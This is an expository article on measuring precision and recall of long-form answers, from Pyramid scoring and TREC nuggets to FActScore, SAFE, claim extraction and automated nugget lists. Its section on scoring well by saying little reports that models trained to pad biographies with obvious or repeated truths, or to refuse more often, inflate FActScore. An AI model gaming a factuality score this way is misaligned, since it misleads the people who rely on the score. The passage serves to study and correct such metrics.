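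The two annotators' scores for a single summary differed by an average of 0.062 in the original version and 0.056 in the modified one. Nenkova and colleagues treat summaries whose scores differ by less than 0.06 as equally informative, so changing the annotator could shift a score by about as much as the smallest difference they consider meaningful.

The original score also brings back the difficulty that assessors had before the definitions pilot. To find *X*, an annotator has to divide up all the content that is not in the pyramid, and many annotators at DUC 2005 were unsure how to do this. The modified score does not require this step, and it correlated slightly better with overall ratings from two NIST assessors (0.81 and 0.90, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 for the original). This fits the pilot, in which people found it easier to look for listed facts than to count everything in a text.

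### How many reference summaries a score needs

To find out how many human summaries a pyramid needs, Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of articles. They scored each summary against pyramids of different sizes built from the others and took the nine-summary pyramid as the correct standard. With one reference, a summary's score could vary by up to 0.5, depending on who wrote the reference.

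| Summaries in the pyramid | Better summary ranked clearly below a worse one | Any wrong comparison | Average rank correlation with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 35% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 3% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1% | 18% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 1.00 |

The "any wrong comparison" column includes milder mistakes, such as finding a difference between two summaries that are equal under the standard. The last column comes from a separate check in which they ranked five summaries at a time, and its final figure is based on only three pyramids. They conclude that four or five summaries are enough for material like theirs.

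Scores can be misleading when a pyramid is built from too few summaries. For example, one summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a pyramid of three summaries but 0.52 against a pyramid of nine. It had left out several facts about the airline's failed talks with Cathay Pacific and the end of a strike. Those facts had low weights in the small pyramid but were among the most often mentioned in the larger one.

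Simone Teufel and Hans van Halteren studied the same question with a larger pool of summaries and estimated that 20 to 30 reference summaries were needed. Nenkova and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard each team set. Teufel and van Halteren required almost the same ranking every time, even among summaries with nearly equal scores, whereas Nenkova's team treated small differences in score as ties.

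A score can be stable even if the list of facts is incomplete. Nenkova and Passonneau found about 34 to 40 distinct units in four summaries and about 60 in ten. Van Halteren and Teufel found that new facts kept appearing in 50 summaries of a single text. If a fact is missing from five summaries, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is unimportant.

### Pooling judgements of what is vital

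At TREC, a single assessor still decided which nuggets were vital. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) showed that this decision could greatly affect scores, because an answer with no vital nuggets scored zero, however many other nuggets it contained. A question about the F16 fighter aircraft had only one vital nugget, that the first F16s were built in 1974. The median score was zero for 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

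Lin and Demner-Fushman kept the existing nuggets but asked nine more assessors to classify each one as vital or not. A nugget's weight is the number of assessors who called it vital, divided by the highest number for any nugget on that question. Recall is then the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of the nuggets on the list.

For AARP, an American organisation for older people, the weights were:

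| Nugget | Original label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest seniors' organisation | vital | 1.0 |
| Membership from age 50 | vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues-paying organisation | vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | not vital | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | not vital | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | not vital | 0.1 |
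| Receives millions from product endorsements | not vital | 0.1 |
| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | not vital | 0.0 |

The weights add up to 3.9. Recall for an answer that mentions only the volunteers and the research spending rises from zero to 0.3/3.9 (8%). An answer that mentions only the membership age and the number of members drops from 2/4 (50%) to 1.7/3.9 (44%). The two nearly identical nuggets about endorsements both stay on the list because the extra assessors judged only importance.

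With all ten sets of judgements, the number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years. The pooled rankings of systems also matched the individual assessors' rankings more closely than the official rankings did. Average agreement on Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.88–0.92 to 0.93–0.94. Part of this gain was automatic, since each assessor had contributed to the pool. Most of the gain came from adding a second assessor, but Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend about five to reduce the number of zero medians.

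Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, report that NIST tried the method at TREC 2006 alongside the official scores. The pooled scores revealed significant differences in 617 of the 1,711 possible pairs of runs, compared with 557 for the single-assessor scores. The extra work took each assessor a couple of hours. The assessors who had written the lists classified their own nuggets a second time and sometimes changed their minds. For a question about Prince Edward's wedding, one assessor first marked the couple's long courtship as vital and later as not vital.

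Pooling the judgements changed only recall. Precision still depended on an allowance of 100 characters per nugget, so at TREC 2006 a false sentence lowered an answer's score no more than a true but unlisted sentence of the same length did.

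## Checking every claim in an answer, from 2023

The TREC assessors had found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer, but a language model can list them all in seconds. Although it is still hard to tell where one fact ends and the next begins, a model can split thousands of answers into claims cheaply. A person or another model can then check each claim.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used score based on this idea. If an answer makes *n* claims and a chosen source supports *S* of them, its precision is *S* ÷ *n*. A system's FActScore is the average precision of its answers, excluding questions it declined to answer. The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. The researchers tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia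 as the source, because that combination comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three.

FActScore collected biographies of 183 people from three systems. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote without searching the web, while PerplexityAI searched it first. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then checked every claim against Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The annotation cost about $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled the same claims. They agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI.

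| System | Claims per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | No answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

Irrelevant claims count as failures here. If they were excluded, PerplexityAI would score about 85%. If refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT would drop from 58.3% to 50.0%.

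Unsupported claims were often not plain errors. The researchers examined 30 of them from PerplexityAI and found that 13 conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven mostly concerned things, such as a film role, that a page would probably have mentioned if they were true, so judging them unsupported relied on the closed-world assumption. Five were subjective, and annotators had mislabeled three.

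### From an answer to a verdict

Later systems automate the whole process, usually in four steps:

1. **Splitting.** A model divides the answer into claims, often one sentence at a time. Some systems first remove opinions, advice and other material that nobody could check.
2. **Adding context.** "He came back from a holiday" becomes "Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday before discovering penicillin", because a search for "he" would be useless.
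3. **Finding evidence.** FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), sends a series of Google queries for each claim and refines them as results come in.
4. **Giving a verdict.** A model reads the claim and the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

Checking claims separately can miss errors in how the claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports each claim for at least one of the men, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%.

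Min and colleagues also compared automatic verdicts with their human ones, and report estimating a system's score to within two percentage points. No single checker was that accurate for all three systems. One based on the small open model LLaMA was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. One based on ChatGPT was off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points respectively. Both checkers ranked the three systems correctly, but an evaluator would need human scores to know which to use for a new system.

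These figures also compare totals, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the LLaMA checker did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so its totals tended to be too high.

Newer systems still have this bias. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, measured how many unsupported claims several methods accepted on a set of answers that people had annotated:

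| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% |

VeriScore extracts only checkable claims, and VeriFastScore uses a model trained to extract and judge them in one pass. EAVer uses a single agent for the whole process, which groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when it is unsure of a group, and keeps a short note of the evidence for later claims. This avoids many searches, but EAVer is only slightly better than VeriFastScore at catching errors, and on a second test set it accepted more unsupported claims (42% against 38%).

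Suppose an answer makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, and a checker recognises all 80. If the checker also accepts 36% of the false claims, the measured precision is 87%. If it accepts 66% of them, as SAFE does, the measured precision is 93%.

### The same errors over a longer list

Precision also depends on how finely a method splits the text. Suppose an answer contains two errors. If a method splits the answer into 10 claims, precision is 8/10, or 80%. If another method splits the true parts more finely and produces 20 claims, precision for the same answer is 18/20, or 90%. For example, the second method could split "Fleming was at St Mary's Hospital in London" into three claims (he worked at a hospital, it was St Mary's, and St Mary's is in London) but keep the false statement "The discovery came in 1938" as one. Splitting the false parts more finely would lower precision.

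There is no natural place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could yield one claim for each state, and eventually the claim "California exists". They ran four methods on the same answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same model, and got lists of very different lengths:

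| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

If each list contained the same 1,000 errors, precision would be 87% with VeriScore's list and 96% with DnD's. About 3,000 of DnD's claims do not follow from Copilot's answers, so a grader using that list would be checking some statements that Copilot never made. VeriScore rarely distorts an answer, but it misses almost half of the checkable content, including any errors there.

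Claimify is Metropolitansky and Larson's own method. It first removes anything that can't be checked, and this stage accounts for much of its advantage. It then looks for ambiguous wording and drops a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on its meaning. At most 5.4% of sentences were dropped for this reason. Finally, it splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts any context it has added in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A language model produced the percentages in the table. The researchers checked its judgements on 80 claims by hand and disagreed with five of them on whether the claim followed from the answer.

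A claim can follow from the answer and still lose important context. In one example, a sentence describes a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might fail a check because he opposes regulation in healthcare. When the researchers restored missing context and searched Google again, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12–13% of those from the other methods. Claimify's advantage is therefore much smaller on this measure than in coverage.

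In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators inspect 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers. The annotators judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. In one answer, for example, the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim included the drop without the condition. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer, mainly links between statements, such as cause and effect.

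VERIFACT uses three models to find incomplete and missing claims, then rewrites the incomplete ones and adds the missing ones. On answers chosen because SAFE often failed on them, it reduced the share of incomplete claims from 56.7% to 22.5% and the number of missing facts per answer from 1.22 to 0.76.

When annotators completed the faulty claims themselves, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Far fewer claims were supported and more were contradicted, so the incomplete claims had made the models look more accurate than they were. If the same proportion applied to the 12.7% of claims that were faulty in the first sample, repairs would change about 3% of all verdicts.

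Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, report a much higher failure rate for SAFE, with 39 problems among 57 claims, but they examined only one answer and counted repeated claims as failures. Repetition is hard to avoid when a method processes one sentence at a time. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) had recommended splitting the answer into sentences first because models such as ChatGPT lost or invented information when they processed the whole answer at once. With newer models, Wan and colleagues came closest to the human count of claims by processing at least 28 sentences together.

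*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids most splitting by checking simple sentences whole. It examines the parts separately only when the people and things in a sentence have complicated connections. This prevents many bad splits, but one false part is enough to fail a sentence. Min and colleagues had rejected whole sentences as a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

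### Scoring well by saying little

Even with a perfect list of claims and perfect verdicts, precision does not measure how much information an answer contains. In the FActScore tests, the small versions of the open models Alpaca and Vicuna both had a precision of about 40%. Alpaca made 17 claims per biography, about 7 supported and 10 unsupported, while Vicuna made 46, about 18 supported and 27 unsupported. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score better by refusing more questions or stating fewer facts, and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside FActScore. Most later work on long answers has still measured precision, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*.

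A model can also score well with long answers that say almost nothing. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of the open model Mistral-7B to write obvious statements about people and another to repeat easy facts. Mistral-7B's FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0% with obvious statements and to 78.0% with repetition. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious.

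The correction, CORE, compares each claim with statements that would be true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists", and gives more weight to claims that are harder to predict from those statements. It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which none implies another. With this filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%, while GPT-2 dropped to 0.7%. The filter removes the benefit of padding, but a short answer with one surprising and true claim would still get full marks.

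### A target number of true claims

Wei and colleagues added a form of recall to deal with short answers. They set a target, *K*, for the number of supported claims an answer should contain, and calculate:

recall at *K* = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at *K* ÷ (precision + recall at *K*)

If *S* is zero, so is F1@K. When *S* is less than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*n* + *K*). This is the equal-weight F-measure from the MUC contests, with *K* in place of the number of facts in the reference.

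The earlier penicillin answer made ten claims, of which eight were true. With a target of 16, it and some variations would score as follows:

| Answer | True claims | All claims | Precision | Recall at 16 | F1@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that Fleming discovered penicillin | 1 | 1 | 100% | 6% | 12% |
| The original answer | 8 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| The original, plus the Oxford team | 9 | 11 | 82% | 56% | 67% |
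| The original, plus "London is a city" | 9 | 11 | 82% | 56% | 67% |
| The original, plus eight obvious truths | 16 | 18 | 89% | 100% | 94% |

With recall at *K*, the one-sentence answer no longer scores best. However, recall at *K* counts true statements of any kind, rather than the particular facts in a reference. The fact that the Oxford team turned penicillin into a medicine counts exactly as much as the fact that London is a city. With a target of eight, the original answer would have a recall at *K* of 100%, although it covers only five of the eight reference items.

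The formula also makes guessing worthwhile. Below the target, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is greater than *S* ÷ (*n* + *K*), which is half the current F1@K. For the original answer this is 8/26, so adding a claim with a 31% chance of being true would raise the expected score.

Evaluators usually base the target *K* on the number of claims in a sample of model answers. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the median. Liu and colleagues object that a fixed target overstates coverage on simple questions and understates it on complex ones. Wan and colleagues add that the target depends on the extraction method, so splitting answers into finer claims also raises *K*.

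They propose a different target, *K*′, which is the number of claims that human annotators find in the particular answer. Recall then falls as the number of supported claims moves away from *K*′ in either direction:

recall at *K*′ = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(*γ* × |*S* − *K*′|))

The constant *γ* controls how quickly it falls. This penalises a method for extracting the same claim several times but does not measure coverage. For an answer with only one claim, which is true, *S* and *K*′ are both 1, so precision and recall are perfect.

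The new score is more useful for comparing extraction methods. On Wan and colleagues' test set, human claims and verdicts gave an average score of 0.792, compared with 0.960 from SAFE, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.780 from their own system, FaStfact. FaStfact's average is close to the human one partly because its errors in opposite directions offset each other. It scored biographies at 0.677, compared with a human score of 0.522, and a set of open-ended questions at 0.774, compared with 0.889.

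### Racing decisions with a complete list of facts

To measure coverage properly, an evaluator needs to know which facts an answer should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 racing, where a program can derive these facts from timing data. Its benchmark has 7,253 decision instances from 157 races. One kind of decision is the undercut, in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to gain time on fresh ones. An explanation of an undercut should identify the move and give the lap on which each driver stopped, whether the move worked, and the time gained.

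Each model received the race data and explained decisions in English, Spanish or Portuguese. A language model extracted the claims, and a program compared them with the data. Santillana tested six leading models on a sample of 207 instances. These are the results for three of them in two languages:

| Model | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Portuguese | 88.7% | 46.2% | 60.8% |
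| GPT-5.5 | Portuguese | 88.6% | 51.1% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese | 81.5% | 84.4% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | English | 87.8% | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | English | 86.1% | 52.8% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 89.7% | 73.0% | 80.5% |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was the most precise of the six models but covered fewer than half of the relevant facts and ranked last by F1. This result, the paper's main example, is extreme. Grok's lead in precision over GPT-5.5 was 0.1 points, and in English Grok had the highest F1. The most precise model came second by F1 in both English and Spanish. Precision and F1 ranked the models differently in all three languages.

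Santillana also tried telling five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Average recall fell from 60% to 47%, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that the original prompt did not cause the low coverage. But Grok's recall fell from 84% to 27%, which suggests that prompt wording matters a great deal or that something went wrong in the scoring. Santillana warns that failed claim extractions can count as zero without notice, and reports that they reversed a ranking until the answers were rescored.

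A second test, on weather forecasts, gives clearer support for measuring errors and completeness separately. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models (86%) but by far the highest recall (85%), and ranked first by F1. Grok had the highest precision (95%) but covered only 51% of the facts.

The lists are complete only for the kinds of fact that the program can recognise, and the same limit affects precision. One model wrote that a driver had been protecting a teammate, named the teammate as Verstappen and linked the move to a title fight. The data contained neither the name nor the title fight, but the answer still got a perfect precision score because the program did not check for claims of that kind. Small models that Santillana trained on template-written explanations reached an F1 of about 98%, partly by reproducing the templates, which state the facts on the list.

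### When a short answer is enough

Low recall is sometimes acceptable. Someone who will act on an answer may prefer three reliable facts to ten that include two errors, especially if they can ask for more. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that in healthcare or finance even a minor inaccuracy can lead to a harmful decision or a financial loss. Their method for correcting answers therefore removes claims it cannot verify and tries to fix those it classifies as false. In one example this helped raise precision from 42% to 93%.

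For such uses, precision can reasonably count for more than recall, but a short answer is safe only if the reader doesn't need what it leaves out. An account of how penicillin became a medicine can omit allergies, but omitting them could be dangerous when a patient asks whether to take penicillin, even if every claim in the answer is true.

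## Building lists of facts an answer should contain, from 2024

Santillana could list everything that belonged in an explanation of a tyre change because timing data covered the whole race. Most questions have no such data, so evaluators must build the list another way before they can measure recall. Since 2024 they have taken its facts from written answers, pools of documents, other models' answers, web searches and specially drafted rubrics. Recall depends heavily on where the list came from, because a relevant fact missing from the list doesn't affect the score, whether or not the answer includes it.

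### One written answer

RAGChecker, a toolkit by Ru and colleagues, starts from one reference answer per question. A language model splits the reference into claims, and recall is the share of those claims that the tested answer entails.

This list cannot contain a fact that the writer of the reference left out. If the penicillin reference had not mentioned the Oxford team, an answer would have earned no credit for explaining the team's work. The score therefore measures partly how complete an answer is and partly how closely it follows one writer's choice of facts.

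Ru and colleagues assembled 4,162 questions in ten subject areas from existing datasets. In six of the areas, they used GPT-4 to expand short reference answers into long ones. GPT-4 was also one of the four models they tested, and it had the highest recall, 53.0% with the better of two search methods, compared with 48.3–50.4% for the others. It may have been the best model, but the lists of facts could also have favoured it, since its expanded answers determined some of the facts on them.

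To check the scores, two annotators compared 280 pairs of answers for completeness. RAGChecker's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the annotators' preferences, compared with 0.72 between the two annotators. Ru and colleagues report that their toolkit matched human preferences better than any rival. In their results, however, a measure that compares the overall meaning of two texts, without splitting them into facts, had a higher rank correlation for completeness (0.61 to RAGChecker's 0.58).

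A list is still more useful to a developer than an overall similarity score, because it can show where a fact was lost. With the better search method, the retrieved documents contained 83.5% of the reference items, but GPT-4 used only about 60% of the items available to it, so more facts were lost in writing the answer than in the search.

### Nuggets from a pool of documents

In 2024 TREC returned to nuggets for a contest between systems that search a collection and write an answer from what they find. The organisers took 301 queries from the logs of the search engine Bing, such as "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". Answers could have up to 400 words. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe AutoNuggetizer, which automates the work that TREC assessors did by hand in 2003:

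1. A model judges which documents in a pool are relevant to the query.
2. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents in batches and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads each answer and marks every nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported.

The main score is the fraction of vital nuggets on the list that the answer fully supports. It measures only recall, so false statements elsewhere in the answer don't lower it.

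The list can contain only facts that appear in the pooled documents, and on a broad subject it is limited to the 20 highest-ranked facts. An answer can therefore score 100% and still omit something important. Relevant facts found only outside the pool earn no credit.

The list can also count one fact several times. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft list for the slave trade query. Three of its vital nuggets are that African rulers' involvement was crucial to the trade, that their cooperation made a large-scale trade possible, and that their complicity was essential to its scale. An answer that made this point once could have earned credit for all three. The NIST assessor who edited the draft kept only one of them and split another vital nugget, about the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors, into three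 non-vital ones.

The same report shows one answer to this query scored in two ways. In the first, models made the list and did the matching. In the second, an assessor edited the list and did the matching:

| | Automatic | Human-edited list, human matching |
|---|---|---|
| Vital nuggets fully supported | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| All nuggets fully supported | 6 of 15 (40%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

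The difference comes partly from the lists and partly from the matching. Both lists include the nugget that rulers transported captives to slave forts on the coast. The answer mentions the coast but no forts, and GPT-4o accepted this while the assessor did not. On the exchange of slaves for firearms, the assessor gave full credit for the word "guns" and GPT-4o only partial credit.

For the 2025 contest, the organisers replaced short queries with requests of several sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AutoNuggetizer in which four models draft nuggets and a fifth step merges the drafts. The list therefore depends less on one model's choices, but it is still limited to facts in the documents. The organisers also assign each nugget to a part of the request, such as athletes' pay or the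 influence of business in a request about sport. They count a part as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. This shows whether an answer ignored part of the request, but an answer can get credit for covering a large subject with a single fact.

### Agreement on systems and on single answers

Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones for 45 systems on 56 of the 2024 queries. For 36 queries, assessors edited an automatic draft of the nuggets, which took about an hour per query. For the other 20, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per query. For all 56 queries, they matched nuggets to answers by hand.

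When the researchers averaged each system's scores over all the queries, the automatic and human rankings agreed well. Kendall's tau was 0.887 for the edited lists and 0.727 for the lists written from scratch. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.887 means the two methods put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Part of the gap between the two taus comes from the lists written from scratch covering fewer queries, since tau fell to 0.826 on a sample of 20 queries with edited lists. The assessors who edited drafts may also have stayed close to the drafts' wording.

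Agreement was much weaker when the researchers ranked the answers to a single query. The average tau was 0.49 for the edited lists and ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the different lists and scores. A tau of 0.49 means the methods agree on the order of about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. Averaging over many queries cancels much of this disagreement. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method is inadequate for finding what is wrong with an individual answer.

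Keeping the human-edited lists and automating only the matching raised the average tau for single queries from 0.49 to 0.66. GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of the edited nuggets as fully supported compared with their 36%. A judge that is equally strict with every system lowers the scores without changing the ranking. The study did not have a second person match the same nuggets, so it did not measure how much two people would also disagree.

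Good agreement on rankings can also come from comparisons that are easy to get right. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a check by Clarke and Dietz on 75 systems, in which tau between manual and automatic assessments was 0.89. When Clarke and Dietz kept only the top 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51. A developer choosing between two strong systems should therefore expect less reliable guidance than the 0.89 suggests.

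DoGMaTiQ writes nuggets as questions with accepted answers. "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" can accept both "305 feet" and "93 meters", whereas a list of statements might contain a separate nugget for each. Li and colleagues tested it on RAGTIME, a TREC task in which systems write reports from news in several languages. When the same automatic judge did the matching, system rankings from DoGMaTiQ's lists and from human-written lists correlated with a tau of 0.734.

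Tau was only 0.505 against scores that people produced from start to finish. It was slightly higher, at 0.578, when people wrote the lists and the matching was automatic, which suggests that most of the remaining disagreement came from the matching.

The choice of which nuggets to keep also mattered. Li and colleagues tried keeping the facts found most often in the documents, a rule based on the Pyramid method. This gave a tau of 0.541 with the human lists, lower than the 0.591 from random selection. Selecting nuggets by 19 criteria, such as relevance and clarity, gave the 0.734. A fact can recur in many news articles because it is routine background, so repetition across articles is a weaker sign of importance than agreement among people writing summaries.

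Even a human-written list covers only part of what systems write. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), assessors checked 24,399 sentences from the reports, and 9,485 (39%) mentioned at least one nugget. The other sentences could be padding or useful facts missing from the list, and nugget recall does not distinguish between the two.

### Facts from other models' answers

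Another way to build a list is to ask several models the question and keep the correct claims from their answers. Liu and colleagues did this for FactRBench, a set of 1,096 questions published with VERIFACT. For 649 of the questions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote an answer. VERIFACT extracted the claims and checked them with Google searches, and the researchers combined the supported claims into a list.

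The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums on subjects such as science and history. Each had at least two human answers with more than 35 upvotes, and the researchers took the reference facts from those answers.

A list of the first kind cannot contain a fact that all four models overlooked, so it hides any gap in knowledge that they share. It also favours the models that supplied it. Liu and colleagues mark those models' scores as possibly inflated. The table shows the recall of six of the twelve models they tested, with each model's rank among the twelve:

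| Model | Supplied facts? | Recall, model-made lists | Recall, Reddit lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 77.1% (1st) | 16.5% (5th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | yes | 70.7% (2nd) | 17.5% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 69.4% (3rd) | 15.9% (7th) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 68.4% (4th) | 13.8% (9th) |
| Mistral 123B | no | 67.3% (5th) | 16.6% (4th) |
| Mistral 24B | no | 61.5% (8th) | 17.5% (2nd) |

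The four supplier models take the first four places on their own lists but are scattered through the ranking on the Reddit lists. This change in order suggests favouritism but doesn't prove it, because the questions also differ and the Reddit scores are close together. Favouritism does not explain the overall drop in scores, because models that supplied nothing also lost between 39 and 51 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of human answers. The Reddit lists are also incomplete, since they omit anything that the people answering did not bother to write.

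Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a list made from documents. Ten of the RAGTIME systems used a report-writing method that plans around nuggets and runs on Llama. When Llama also wrote the reference nuggets, those ten systems scored unusually high, and tau between the resulting rankings and those from human lists fell to 0.319. Their main version avoided this by having Claude write the nuggets, but they expect the problem would return if the report-writing method also ran on Claude.

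### Facts from retrieved sources

Jafari and colleagues build the list for each question from retrieved documents instead of answers. The documents come from Wikipedia for biography questions and from Google for LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. A model extracts the facts from each passage, and a further step merges near-duplicates. The judge then rates the importance of the remaining facts.

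The lists cannot include facts that the search missed. They are also short, averaging 11.4 facts for a biography and 7.4 for a LongFact question, so the choice of facts can raise or lower recall. Most answers will cover a list of only famous facts but not a list of obscure details from one page. The extraction prompt calls for facts that offer "new insights or something unusual", which makes obscure details more likely.

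A narrow search also lowers precision, because the same documents are used to check the answer's claims. On the biographies, the six models' precision was between 6.3% and 14.1%. ChatGPT had scored 58% on the same 183 people in Min and colleagues' human check. GPT-4o mini, a later model, was probably more accurate than its 13.3% score suggests. It made about 28 claims per biography, while the retrieved text yielded about 11 facts, so many of its claims had no matching fact, whether or not they were true.

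Jafari and colleagues conclude that models generally do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for all six models on the biographies and on LongForm, a set of mixed writing requests. Their LongFact results are different:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5% | 37.9% |
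| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% |

Half of the models have higher recall than precision. GPT-4o mini has the lowest precision on LongFact according to the paper's text, but the highest according to its table.

We learn little about models by comparing their recall with their precision, because the evaluator controls recall through the choice of facts on the list. Jafari and colleagues found that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list, so cutting the list to those facts would raise recall and leave precision unchanged.

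### Rubrics for questions with many good answers

Liu and colleagues removed questions such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" from FactRBench because nobody could list every acceptable fact. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* describes GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta that includes such questions. It has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most taken with smart glasses. A typical question is what a dish is and how to prepare it.

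Gemini 3.1 Pro searches the web and drafts a structured rubric for each question. It then checks its sources and searches again for anything it missed. Fixed rules turn the rubric into yes-or-no checks, about 15 per question, which human annotators revise. The rules depend on the kind of content:

- A single fact becomes one check.
- A list on which every entry is necessary, such as a dish's core ingredients, becomes one check per entry.
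- A list of acceptable options becomes a minimum, such as "at least two of these seven dishes", plus less important checks that reward further options.
- A process becomes one check for each step and another for the order of the steps, so a shuffled recipe no longer passes every check.

The minimum solves much of the restaurant problem, since two answers can name different dishes and both pass. But the check lists the acceptable options, and a valid dish gets no credit if neither Gemini nor the annotators thought of it, so an answer that named only such dishes would fail.

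Each check belongs to one of three levels: critical, valuable or background. The judge decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. Each level then gets a score:

level score = (met + ½ partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

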